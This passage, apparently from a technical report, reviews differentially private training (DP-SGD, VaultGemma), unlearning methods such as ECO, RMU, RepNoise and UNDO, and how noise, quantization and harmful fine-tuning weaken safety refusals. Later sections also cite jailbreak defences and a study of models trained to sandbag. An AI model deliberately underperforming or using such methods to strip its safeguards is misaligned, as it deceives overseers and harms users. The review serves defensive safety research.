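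3. It clips each gradient. A gradient is an arrow with one coordinate per weight, and clipping shortens any arrow longer than a limit C to length C without turning it. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides by B.
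5. It uses the result to update the weights, then starts again with a new batch.
6. A program called a privacy accountant works out ε and δ for the whole run from σ, B/N and the number of steps.

The gradient that reaches the weights is therefore

g̃ = (1/B) · [Σ clip(gᵢ) + σC · N(0, I)]

where gᵢ is the gradient of record i, N(0, I) is a list of standard Gaussian draws and σ is the noise multiplier. Without clipping, one strange record could have a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it. With clipping, adding or removing a record moves the sum by at most C, which is the sensitivity that Gaussian noise requires.

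A training run may take 100,000 steps, and each one releases another noisy answer about the same data. The total ε stays manageable because the batches are random and secret, so an observer cannot tell which steps used a given record. For example, a computation with ε = 1 that runs on a random 1% of the records has an ε of ln(1 + 0.01 × (e − 1)), or about 0.017, for the whole dataset. The privacy accountant combines this reduction with a tight version of the composition rules.

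### Why large batches help

The amount of noise added to the sum of the gradients doesn't depend on the batch size B, but where the records' gradients agree, their sum grows with B. Dividing by B leaves noise with standard deviation σC/B in each coordinate. McKenna and colleagues set C to 1 and call this quantity the noise-batch ratio.

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with about a billion weights, with DP-SGD from the first step. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* that the noise multiplier was 0.614 and the average batch contained about 518,000 sequences of text. The noise on each weight was therefore about 1.2 millionths of C. Across a billion weights, this gives a noise vector about 0.04C long, while the average of the clipped gradients can be at most C long. With the same multiplier and batches of 1,024, the noise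 vector would have been about 19C long, far larger than any signal from the gradients.

Without noise, developers can usually replace one large batch with several small ones and get much the same model. With DP-SGD, each small batch would get the full amount of noise, so large batches work better. But their returns diminish as they grow, because each record is used in more of the steps, which requires a higher noise multiplier for the same privacy guarantee.

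By the same arithmetic, noise is a bigger problem for larger models. The length of the noise arrow grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with 100 times as many weights gets ten times as much noise, while the limit on the signal stays at C. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) studied this layer by layer in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*. Under a standard rule for choosing the size of each update, they found that the signal's share of the update shrinks with the square root of the layer's width, so it halves when layers are four times as wide. They stress that noisy training can still produce a useful model when the noise is larger than the signal. This fits the earlier example, in which a steady pull from the data eventually outgrew the noise.

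### Trading data, computing and privacy

To measure these effects, McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models, which fill in hidden words instead of writing text. The models had between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters and were trained at 18 noise levels and without noise. The researchers used the results to estimate the lowest achievable loss for any combination of computing power, number of records and ε.

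More computing power keeps improving a language model trained without noise, even at very large scales, but with noise the improvement almost stops at some point unless the developer also finds more records or accepts a larger ε. The table gives the researchers' estimates of where this happens. It shows the loss as perplexity, which here measures how well the model predicts the hidden words.

| Records | ε | Arithmetic operations before gains stop | Best model size | Perplexity |
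|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 4.6 million | 1,450 |
| 100,000 | 16 | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 17 million | 270 |
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 17 million | 42 |
| 10 million | 16 | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 70 million | 8.6 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 8.5 × 10²² | 330 million | 3.9 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 330 million | 3.4 |

Training on more data can lower the loss as much as loosening the privacy guarantee. Ten million records at ε = 64 and 100 million at ε = 4 lead to the same loss, and one million at ε = 64 and ten million at ε = 4 lead to almost the same loss. A developer therefore could not set a capability ceiling by choosing ε alone, because a company with more data can train a more capable model at the same ε.

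Noise also changes the best way to use a given amount of computation. With 10²² operations, the best model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without noise. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter, but with noise the best ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000 for ε between 1 and 10. Even the noise for ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against attempts to tell whether a record was in the data, changed training considerably. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally at an ε of about 10 could take data from a billion people and some 10²³ operations.

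The researchers trained every model with batches of 1,024 and calculated the effect of larger batches, assuming that only the noise-batch ratio matters. When they checked this on their smallest model, smaller batches sometimes gave a lower loss at the same ratio, which they could not fully explain. Still, a revised version of the method later predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%.

### VaultGemma

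Google released VaultGemma's weights in September 2025. The developers trained it on the same mixture of text as the earlier Gemma 2, about 13 trillion tokens, which they cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips and processed about 53 trillion tokens, so the model saw each sequence about four times on average.

The guarantee covers one sequence, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. That δ is roughly one divided by the number of sequences, about 13 billion, although Dwork and colleagues wanted it to be much smaller than that. The choice of a single sequence as the unit matters more in practice, because a long paper fills several sequences and the sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted as a separate record. By the rule for groups, seven copies at ε = 2 could change the odds by a factor of up to e¹⁴,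 or about 1.2 million.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compared the model with Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size that Google trained without this noise, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |

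VaultGemma's developers conclude that private training now gives about the performance of ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The loss varies by task. VaultGemma keeps 58% of Gemma 3's margin over the 25% expected from guessing on ARC-Easy, and 39% on HellaSwag. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, it keeps 28% of Gemma 3's score. Factual recall seems to suffer most, but the two models also learned from different mixtures of text, so noise may not explain the whole gap.

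VaultGemma doesn't seem to have a larger successor. It was still Google's example of differential privacy at production scale in Sinha's June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*.

To test for memorisation, the developers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even when they allowed up to 10% of the text to differ. Every earlier Gemma model had reproduced a detectable share.

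Most of those samples probably appeared only once in the training data. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, chose 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model trained on the same data mixture. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's share rose to 9.8%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers single sequences. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, had explained that the model essentially does not learn a fact from a single sequence, but can generally supply one that many sequences contain.

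### Counting false statements

A low score on TriviaQA doesn't show whether a model declined to answer, said something vague or invented something. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* by asking models to write encyclopedia articles and counting how many of the statements had support.

The main measure was FactScore. A language model splits each generated article into short claims that can be checked one at a time, and a filter removes repeats. For each claim, a search program retrieves passages from the real Wikipedia article on the subject, and a language model judges whether they support the claim. The score is the share of claims that are supported, so an article with four supported claims out of ten scores 40%. A true claim may fail because the Wikipedia article doesn't mention it, so comparisons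 between models are more informative than the scores themselves.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters whose original training data ends in 2020. They added 124 articles about AI and 231 about science, all missing from that data, together with 20,000 other Wikipedia articles. They also tested the models on 250 articles that GPT-J had seen in its original training but that were not part of the fine-tuning. The average scores were:

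| Version of GPT-J | New AI articles | New science articles | Articles from the original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% | 29.7% |
| Fine-tuned without noise | 37.7% | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% | 29.5% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% | 30.6% |

Fine-tuning without noise raised the score on the AI articles by 4.8 points. At ε = 16, only about a fifth of that gain remained. At ε = 8, the model did slightly worse than before fine-tuning, though that small drop could be due to chance. On the science articles, a little over a third of the gain remained at both settings. Many of the scientific ideas had probably appeared elsewhere in the original data, whereas most of the AI products did not exist when that data was collected. The noisy models scored significantly below the noiseless one, except at ε = 16 on the AI articles,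 where significance depended on the statistical test used. The runs also differed in batch size, which was 4,096 with noise and 8 without.

As the last column shows, noise during fine-tuning left the knowledge from earlier training essentially unchanged. Noise interferes with what the model is learning at the time, so a developer can't use it to remove knowledge of a hazardous subject that the model has already learned.

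Graduate students in computer science then checked claims from 30 of the AI topics by hand. For topics on which both models had scored at least 50%, they found support for 54% of the noiseless model's claims and 32% of the claims made by the model trained with noise at ε = 16. Their average ratings for general truthfulness were 0.51 for the noiseless model and 0.43 for the noisy one. For the topics with lower scores, the two models were about equally untruthful, but the noisy one again made fewer supported claims. The students often disagreed with the automatic judge about individual claims, so FactScore is a rough measure, but the noiseless model did better by both methods.

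Noise during pretraining had a larger effect. VaultGemma scored 39.5% on the science articles and 43.2% on the AI articles, while Gemma 3 1B scored 50.4% and 51.9%. Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's data mixture but has twice as many parameters, also did clearly better than VaultGemma on both sets. The 2019 GPT-2, trained before the science articles existed, scored 39.1% on them. VaultGemma was hardly more accurate, although it had very probably seen those articles in training.

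### Why the answers are wrong and not merely missing

A model that hasn't learned a fact still outputs a next token. Ramesh and colleagues found that noisy training spreads the model's probabilities over more candidates. They measured how many tokens it takes to cover 90% of the probability, and the effective vocabulary, which is 4 when the model is as uncertain as it would be with four equally likely tokens. Both numbers rose as ε fell.

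The researchers demonstrated a possible cause in a toy model that only counts which word follows which. They invented 25,000 statements linking a person, a food and a place, declared 2,000 of them true, and drew 200 training examples from those. They then added Laplace noise to the counts and set any negative results to zero. A word pair that never occurred has a count of zero, which the noise makes positive half the time. The model then produced combinations that nothing in its data supported, and did so more often as the noise increased.

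Training with noise can change the order in which a model ranks candidate tokens, as well as flatten their probabilities. Flattening alone would do little to limit the model, because always choosing the most likely token undoes the damage. For each position in a text, Ramesh and colleagues compared the sets of likely tokens from the noisy and noiseless models. At ε = 16, the overlap averaged 0.71 on familiar articles and 0.62 on new ones, where 1 means identical sets. On the familiar articles, the ranking largely survived and the models were about as accurate as before. On the new ones, wrong candidates had moved up the ranking, which no output setting can correct because the model never learned the right order.

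The errors also tend to repeat. When the researchers asked about AlphaEvolve, a coding system from Google DeepMind, the noiseless model correctly described it as a model but wrongly said that it generates molecular structures. Both noisy models called it a video game and supplied details such as its weapons or its studio. Across the AI articles, the noiseless model produced 49 recurring supported claims for every 100 recurring unsupported ones. The model trained at ε = 8 produced 34. Asking several times and trusting the most common answer works when noise is added separately to each answer. Here the noise is fixed in the weights, so the most common answer may be the same false claim.

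### How often a fact must appear

To test how much repetition a model needs to learn a fact despite the noise, Ramesh and colleagues invented facts about fictional places, such as their capitals and currencies. Each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per epoch (one pass through the data), with five facts at each frequency. They trained GPT-2 for 15 epochs with different amounts of noise, starting either from its usual pretrained weights or from random ones. They counted the facts at a given frequency as learned if the model gave the right answers an average probability of at least 50%.

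Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions. At ε = 13 or less it learned none of the facts, even those it saw 900 times over the whole run. For ε = 1,311, Ramesh and colleagues give the threshold as 30 repetitions in one sentence and 7 in another. The lower number is more likely to be right, because they contrast it with 30 for the model that started from random weights. That model learned no facts at any of the lower ε settings.

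These thresholds should not be applied to large models. If each repetition was one record, the dataset had only 580 records, and each batch had 64. At ε = 13 the noise multiplier was 0.7, which gives a noise-batch ratio about 9,000 times VaultGemma's. VaultGemma still learned many facts at a much stricter ε of 2 because it had billions of records to spread the noise over. Ramesh and colleagues infer that models with meaningful privacy guarantees will probably not pick up facts from sensitive data. That is plausible for small datasets but too strong as a general rule. Large models should still lose rare facts first as the noise increases.

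In a separate experiment with a larger dataset, described in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four models with one to two billion parameters. The dataset had about 83,000 examples, which included email addresses and phone numbers repeated up to 50 times. To try to extract this repeated information, they gave each model the text before an address or number and checked whether it produced the rest.

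Without noise or clipping, Gemma 2 2B revealed 47% of the items it had seen five times per epoch and 88% of those it had seen ten times. Clipping alone lowered these figures to 5% and 41%, but on Gemma 3 1B it increased leakage at 50 repetitions. With noise at ε = 5, none of the four models revealed any item in 9,600 attempts. This protection was measured rather than proven, because the guarantee for one record provides almost no assurance for 50 copies. A more persistent attacker might have extracted some items.

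The noise also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Random guessing scores about 33%. Compared with clipping alone, noise cut Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 86% to 74% and Llama 3.2 1B's from 81% to 47%. The researchers also fine-tuned VaultGemma, whose accuracy fell from 64% to 32%, no better than guessing.

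### DP-SGD as a capability ceiling

None of these experiments tested hazardous knowledge or included a WMDP score, so any claim about how DP-SGD would affect what a model knows about nerve agents or viruses is an inference. But the clipping limit and the noise are the same for every document, so they would limit what the model learns about all subjects, and rarely stated facts would tend to disappear first, whether harmful or useful.

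This could help if the missing step in a weapon design appears in only one or two places. But many useful facts in medicine and chemistry are just as rare, and a developer can protect them from the noise only by adding more documents about them.

As with falsified chemical data, the false answers would mislead honest users as well as attackers. Ramesh and colleagues did not test whether further training could teach noisy models to admit uncertainty. They think such training might help but do not expect it to solve the problem.

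The ceiling also applies only to what the model learned under noise. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without adding noise, it later revealed 46% of the addresses and numbers that appeared 50 times per epoch. Its private pretraining did not prevent it from learning them, although it learned them more slowly than the other models did. Someone who holds the weights and has the missing documents could presumably teach it a hazardous subject in the same way, since the original guarantee covers only the records used in pretraining.

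## Noise in a model's prompts, activations and weights

Noise in the gradients affects every subject alike, and it can't remove what a model has already learned. Several other methods start from a trained model and try to make it worse only at a dangerous subject, by damaging the prompt, the activations or the weights. Most tests date from 2024 and 2025 and used models with fewer than ten billion weights, which is small by today's standards.

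### Corrupting the prompt

A language model begins by converting each token of a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. A method called ECO (for "embedding-corrupted") adds noise to these numbers when a prompt concerns a forbidden subject. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, describe how it works:

1. A small language model, trained as a classifier, estimates the probability that the prompt belongs to the forbidden subject.
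2. If the probability is below a threshold, the prompt goes to the main model unchanged.
3. If it is above the threshold, the software adds noise to the embeddings. Changing one number per token is enough.
4. The main model, whose weights never change, answers the damaged prompt as well as it can.

A single number sets the strength of the noise, and the researchers found it by trial and error. Their program tried a slightly higher and a slightly lower value, then moved toward whichever brought the model's score closer to random guessing. They did this once, on the open-weight chat model Zephyr-7B with 100 questions written by GPT-4, and used the same setting for every other model.

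On Zephyr-7B, ECO lowered the WMDP biology score from 64.2% to 24.7%, which is no better than guessing, while the MMLU score stayed at 58.9%. On DeepSeek-V2-Chat, which has 236 billion weights, the biology score fell from 76.5% to 23.2% and the MMLU score stayed at 74.7%.

The MMLU scores stayed the same because the classifier let the general questions through to the original model, which answered them as before. The noise itself is not selective, so if the classifier wrongly flags a question about vaccines, the noise ruins that answer as thoroughly as it would ruin an answer about a weapon.

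Liu and colleagues corrupted the embeddings in several ways and got similar results from each. In one test, models had to forget fictional authors they had learned about in fine-tuning. Replacing numbers in the embeddings with zeros, which involves no randomness, made the answers almost indistinguishable from those of a model that had never been trained on information about them.

With an accurate classifier, the operator could send a stock refusal instead of adding noise. The researchers chose noise to imitate a model that had never learned the subject, which would give a wrong answer rather than refuse. But a refusal would stop an attacker equally well, and it would not mislead honest users whose questions the classifier flags by mistake.

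ECO also does nothing against people who hold the weights, because they can run the model without the classifier.

### Pushing activations towards a random point

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes the weights themselves, so there is no separate classifier to delete. The developer needs a forget set, which is text about the subject that the model should lose, and a retain set, which is text about what it should keep. Fine-tuning then minimises

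L = E‖M(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · E‖M(x_r) − M₀(x_r)‖²

Here M(x) is the model's activations at one chosen layer when it reads a token x, and M₀(x) is the same for the original model. The tokens x_f come from the forget set and x_r from the retain set. The target c·u is the point at distance c from zero in a random direction u, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the layer had only two activations and the target was (8, 6). If a token about anthrax produces the activations (3, −1), the squared distance to the target is 5² + 7², or 74, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Once the activations for most forget tokens are near (8, 6), the later layers receive almost the same numbers regardless of the text, so they have little information about what it says. The other term in the loss penalises changes in how the model processes the retain set.

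The developer draws the direction u once, before training. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to pick each entry at random between 0 and 1 and then scale the vector to length 1. Because the direction is fixed in the finished model, an attacker cannot remove it by averaging.

The direction doesn't have to be random. Li, Pan and colleagues first published the method in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) as CUT, which used a direction calculated from the model's own activations. They subtracted the activations for a prompt that called the model an expert in a hazardous topic from those for a prompt that called it a novice. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score to 29.3%, about the same as RMU's result with a random direction. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random direction with one that represents truthfulness. Two models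 with seven billion weights each still lost the hazardous knowledge and also did better on a test of truthful answers.

Liu and colleagues compared RMU with ECO on Zephyr-7B:

| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.2% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 58.9% |
| RMU | 29.7% | 47.1% | 28.1% | 57.5% |
| ECO | 24.7% | 26.5% | 24.4% | 58.9% |

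RMU removed 88% of the original model's advantage over random guessing in biology but hardly changed its chemistry score, probably because the forget set contained no chemistry. Li and colleagues left chemistry out because they were unsure whether the benefit of including it would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

The overall MMLU score fell only slightly, but scores fell further in subjects close to the removed material. With CUT, Zephyr-7B kept most of its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. In another test, Liu and colleagues used RMU to try to remove the model's knowledge of law while keeping its knowledge of jurisprudence. The law score fell from 45.0% to 27.8%, but the jurisprudence score also fell, from 74.1% to 37.0%, losing three-quarters of its margin over guessing. ECO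 lowered the law score to 24.5% and left jurisprudence at 74.1%, because its classifier could distinguish the two kinds of question.

Li and colleagues found that CUT worked better when the retain set was unrelated to the forget set, because related texts retaught the model some of what it was supposed to lose. They therefore used Wikipedia articles, although they had collected harmless virology texts and adding these to the retain set would have been an obvious remedy. The reteaching is direct evidence of entanglement, since the related texts were ordinary scientific writing.

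RMU is also very sensitive to keywords. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) reports that once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, the model distorts its activations for every later token. A doctor who mentions a dangerous virus in the first sentence could therefore get a useless answer to an unrelated question in the second. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU and similar methods for disturbing activations without regard to which features carry the hazardous knowledge, and proposes a more selective version.

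### Making harmful activations resemble noise

RepNoise, short for "representation noising", is meant for attackers who hold the weights and can fine-tune them. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation noising prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*, argue that ordinary safety training leaves harmful abilities in place and only steers around them, so a little fine-tuning brings them back. Their method tries to remove the information that an attacker would build on. It fine-tunes the model to minimise

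L = ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_ascent

ℓ_stability is the prediction error on harmless text, which should stay low. ℓ_ascent is the error on harmful answers, and the minus sign means that training raises it. ℓ_noise measures how far the activations for harmful text are from a Gaussian distribution, so minimising it makes the activations more like random noise.

The argument for the noise term uses mutual information. If a layer's activations have the same distribution whatever harmful text the model reads, they carry no information about the text, and no later layer can recover any. Training only moves the activations closer to this condition. The software also compares the activations from many texts as a group with Gaussian noise, so a thousand texts could produce a thousand points that together look like noise while each point still identifies its text. The theory therefore explains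 why the method might work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

In the main experiment, Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama 2 7B Chat by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers, at three training speeds. A classifier rated the harmfulness of its replies from 0 to 1. The undefended model scored 0.05 before the attack and between 0.47 and 0.74 after it. With RepNoise, the model scored between 0.08 and 0.13 after the attack. When the noise term was removed from RepNoise, it scored between 0.26 and 0.77, so the noise did contribute here. The model's MMLU score was 46% before the defence was applied and 45% afterwards, and the defended model could still learn harmless tasks.

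The defence had to change the early layers to work. When the researchers kept roughly the first ten layers fixed, an attack raised the score to about 0.73, as high as with no defence. Keeping the last dozen fixed made almost no difference. This supports their view that a defence has to remove information throughout the network, not just near the output.

The protection was narrower than those scores suggest. It held against five kinds of harm that the researchers had left out when building the defence, but the examples of those harms came from the same dataset as the rest. It failed against harmful questions from a different dataset and against stronger attacks that used more data or faster training.

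Later tests were less favourable. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, fine-tuned three models on school mathematics problems mixed with 10% harmful examples. They then measured what share of the replies to malicious instructions was harmful:

| Model | Ordinary safety training | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.8% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.8% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 12.5% | 33.6% |

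RepNoise helped on Llama 2, the model its developers had mainly used, but did worse than ordinary safety training on the other two models. All of these tests measured whether a model would comply with requests about topics such as violent crime or animal abuse, so they provide little evidence about whether RepNoise could remove technical knowledge about pathogens.

### Damaging the weights and repairing them

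A model can behave exactly as if it had never learned a subject and still hold most of the knowledge in its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small language models with 100 million weights. They trained one model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on only the English text. They called the second model the oracle. It represents the ideal result of unlearning Korean because it never learned any.

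They then trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the oracle on both languages, until it behaved almost identically to the oracle. They did the same with a model that started from random weights, then fine-tuned all three on Korean. The bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle, while the model that started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. A similar experiment on removing multiplication and division gave the same result. So even a perfect score on a behavioural test can't show that an ability is gone.

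Distillation trains a student model to copy a teacher model's output probabilities. The student doesn't learn abilities that are hidden in the teacher's weights but don't show in its outputs. For example, if a developer has suppressed the teacher's ability in Korean, the teacher's predictions on Korean text are close to random, so the student doesn't learn Korean from them. But training a student from random weights takes much of the compute that pretraining did.

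Lee and colleagues propose a cheaper version called UNDO, for "unlearn, noise, distil on outputs". The developer first suppresses the unwanted ability with an existing method such as RMU, then makes a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is a weight of the suppressed model, θ′ is the damaged weight, and N is a random number of the size used to initialize a new model's weights. The mixing coefficient α runs from 0 to 1, and β sets the scale of the noise. Distillation then trains the damaged copy to match the suppressed model's outputs until the copy recovers at least 95% of the suppressed model's performance on the abilities to be kept, or has gone through the training data once.

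Suppose α is 0.6, β is 0.1, a weight is 0.05 and the random draw is 0.02. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.02, or 0.0212. Shrinking changes the weight by 0.03, while the noise changes it by only 0.0012. If α and β were both 1, the student would start from entirely random weights.

A larger α made the forbidden ability harder to relearn, but repairing the copy then took more computing. In the language experiment, robustness rose roughly in line with the computing used, and even α = 0.2 gave a noticeable improvement. In the arithmetic experiment, α had to reach about 0.55 to make a meaningful difference. At the strongest settings, UNDO was as robust as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computing. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering would have required checking all of it.

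The noise scale β had much less effect than α. It could help when α was as low as 0.1, but it made little difference at most values of α, and a β of 1 was usually no better than 0.05 or 0.1. The researchers conclude that damaging the whole network is what matters, and that shrinking the weights can do this without added noise.

They did this in their most realistic test, which used WMDP and Gemma 2 2B, with α at 0.25 and β at zero. UNDO made the hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity harder to relearn, but lowered the average MMLU score by 4.88%. Some competing methods achieved a similar trade-off, so UNDO did not clearly outperform them as it had in the smaller experiments. Lee and colleagues suspect that they stopped the repair too early, because it used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training. A large company could afford more, and many companies already distil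 their models to make them cheaper to run.

### What makes these methods selective

In all four methods, something other than noise picks out the dangerous subject:

| Method | What identifies the subject | What gets damaged | Does it work without random numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECO | A classifier | The embeddings of flagged prompts | Yes, with zeros |
| RMU | A forget set | Activations for the forget set | Yes, with a meaningful direction |
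| RepNoise | Examples of harmful answers | Activations for harmful text | Much less well |
| UNDO | An earlier unlearning step | All the weights | Yes, by shrinking them |

Random numbers are a convenient way to destroy information, but they destroy useful facts as readily as dangerous ones, so each method can be only as precise as its classifier or its examples. The developers adjust the amount of noise until the test scores look right, with no proof like differential privacy's, so all four methods are ad hoc degradation.

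The examples don't have to contain every dangerous fact. Li and colleagues removed 122 biosecurity questions from WMDP because they were too sensitive to publish, and later used them as a private test. Models scored similarly on the private and public questions, both before and after CUT. The method therefore generalised to more hazardous facts in the same subject. It is much less clear that CUT would suppress a conclusion that a model could work out from another subject.

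### Noise without a target

Without a classifier or a forget set to target it, noise damages all of a model's behavior, though not equally. Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025) added Gaussian noise to the activations of open-weight models in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*. Harmful outputs rose by up to 27%, while the models' reasoning stayed largely intact. A capability ceiling should do the opposite, limiting what a model can do without weakening its safety guardrails.

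In a more recent test, harmful answers rose by a similar amount, but the model lost more of its ability. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, disturbed Llama 3 8B Instruct in several ways and measured its average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks. They also measured how often it complied with harmful requests, using two automatic judges, the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3. Activation noise is given as a percentage of the activations' normal spread.

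| Disturbance | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | Harmful answers (Llama Guard 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| Strongest weight noise | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% |
| Activation noise of 8% | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% |
| Activation noise of 10% | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% |
| Strongest activation noise | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% |

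Activation noise of 8% roughly doubled harmful answers and lowered accuracy by about seven points. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, a common way to run a model on cheaper hardware, had a similar effect on harmful answers but lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. Like noise, rounding changes each weight by a small amount that has nothing to do with safety, although the change isn't random.

The judges gave different results for the strongest activation noise. Llama Guard 3 classified far more answers as harmful than at 10%, while the HarmBench classifier flagged slightly fewer. The model may have mostly stopped refusing but also become less able to give a coherent harmful answer. Its perplexity on ordinary text had risen from 8.3 to 22.3. Enough noise would make any model harmless, but as the noise increased, this one would first refuse less while still being able to help with harmful requests.

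### Why noise sometimes restores refusals

Wang, Huang and colleagues found that noise could also make a model safer. They added Gaussian noise at four strengths to the weights of a model that had become harmful through fine-tuning. Harmful answers became less common as the noise rose from 0.001 to 0.05, but the model also got worse at the mathematics it had just learned. At 0.1, the harmful score was above 80% and accuracy in mathematics was 0.7%.

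The models in these experiments had been trained differently, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Shahani and colleagues added noise to models whose safety training was intact, so the noise could only weaken it. The model in *Panacea* had been safety-trained and then briefly fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples, some of them harmful. Moderate noise probably disrupted the small, recent changes from fine-tuning more than the older safety training. That would explain why the model refused more often and also lost some of the mathematical ability it had just gained. Stronger noise destroyed the older training as well.

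Earlier work supports this explanation. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open-weight chat models in random directions and counted how often the models refused harmful requests. Small changes, within a region the paper calls the "safety basin", made almost no difference, but beyond a certain distance refusals suddenly collapsed. General ability instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually in every direction. There can therefore be an amount of noise that harms recently learned skills but not refusals.

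*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from inside such a basin. The researchers asked each of nine noisy copies of Qwen2.5 7B for a plan to hack a government database. All nine refused, in different words.

The basin is also much narrower in some directions than in others. *AsFT* (2025) found that a model could move a long way along the direction of its safety training and remain safe, but only a short way along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. In a model with billions of weights, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so only a small part of any random noise falls along the harmful one. Harmful fine-tuning moves the weights directly along it, which helps explain why a few training examples can do more damage than a lot of noise.

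It is uncertain how sharp the edge is. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still describes a sudden collapse, but in *Aligned but Fragile*, doubling the weight noise raised the HarmBench figure only from 14.7% to 16.7%. Part of the difference may come from how harmful replies were counted. Peng and colleagues looked for the wording of a refusal in replies to 80 requests, a method that can count any reply without such wording as harmful, even a useless one.

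Noise also interferes with behaviour that depends on precise conditions. Peng and colleagues found that slightly changing a model's weights made jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past its refusals, much less effective. They warned that attackers could respond by designing prompts that work on several altered copies at once. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence against jailbreaks that adds random noise to the prompt's embeddings and combines the results for each output token. Noise can also work against the developer. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, found that it can raise the scores of models trained or instructed to underperform.

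That finding matters for capability ceilings because a suppressed ability may withstand noise better than the suppression does. If so, adding general noise on top of a targeted suppression method could weaken the suppression before it weakens the ability.

*Panacea* itself uses harmful examples, rather than random noise, to choose how to change the weights. It calculates the direction in which the model's error on harmful answers rises fastest, then moves the weights a fixed distance that way. On Llama 2 7B, this lowered the harmful score from 45.8% to 20.1%, while accuracy in mathematics was 16.7%, compared with 16.2% without the change. A change five times as large lowered the harmful score to 3.4%, but it also lowered accuracy to 6.0%. Directed changes kept more of the useful ability than random ones, but they again needed examples of the behaviour to be removed.

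Noise during training can also make refusals harder to break. *Aligned but Fragile* proposes a short extra stage that shifts the weights slightly in a random direction and in its opposite, then moves them towards whichever gives the lower error on safety examples. With activation noise of 10%, ordinary further safety training lowered Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 25.7% to 21.1%, and the extra stage lowered it to 19.9%, so most of the improvement came from the ordinary training.

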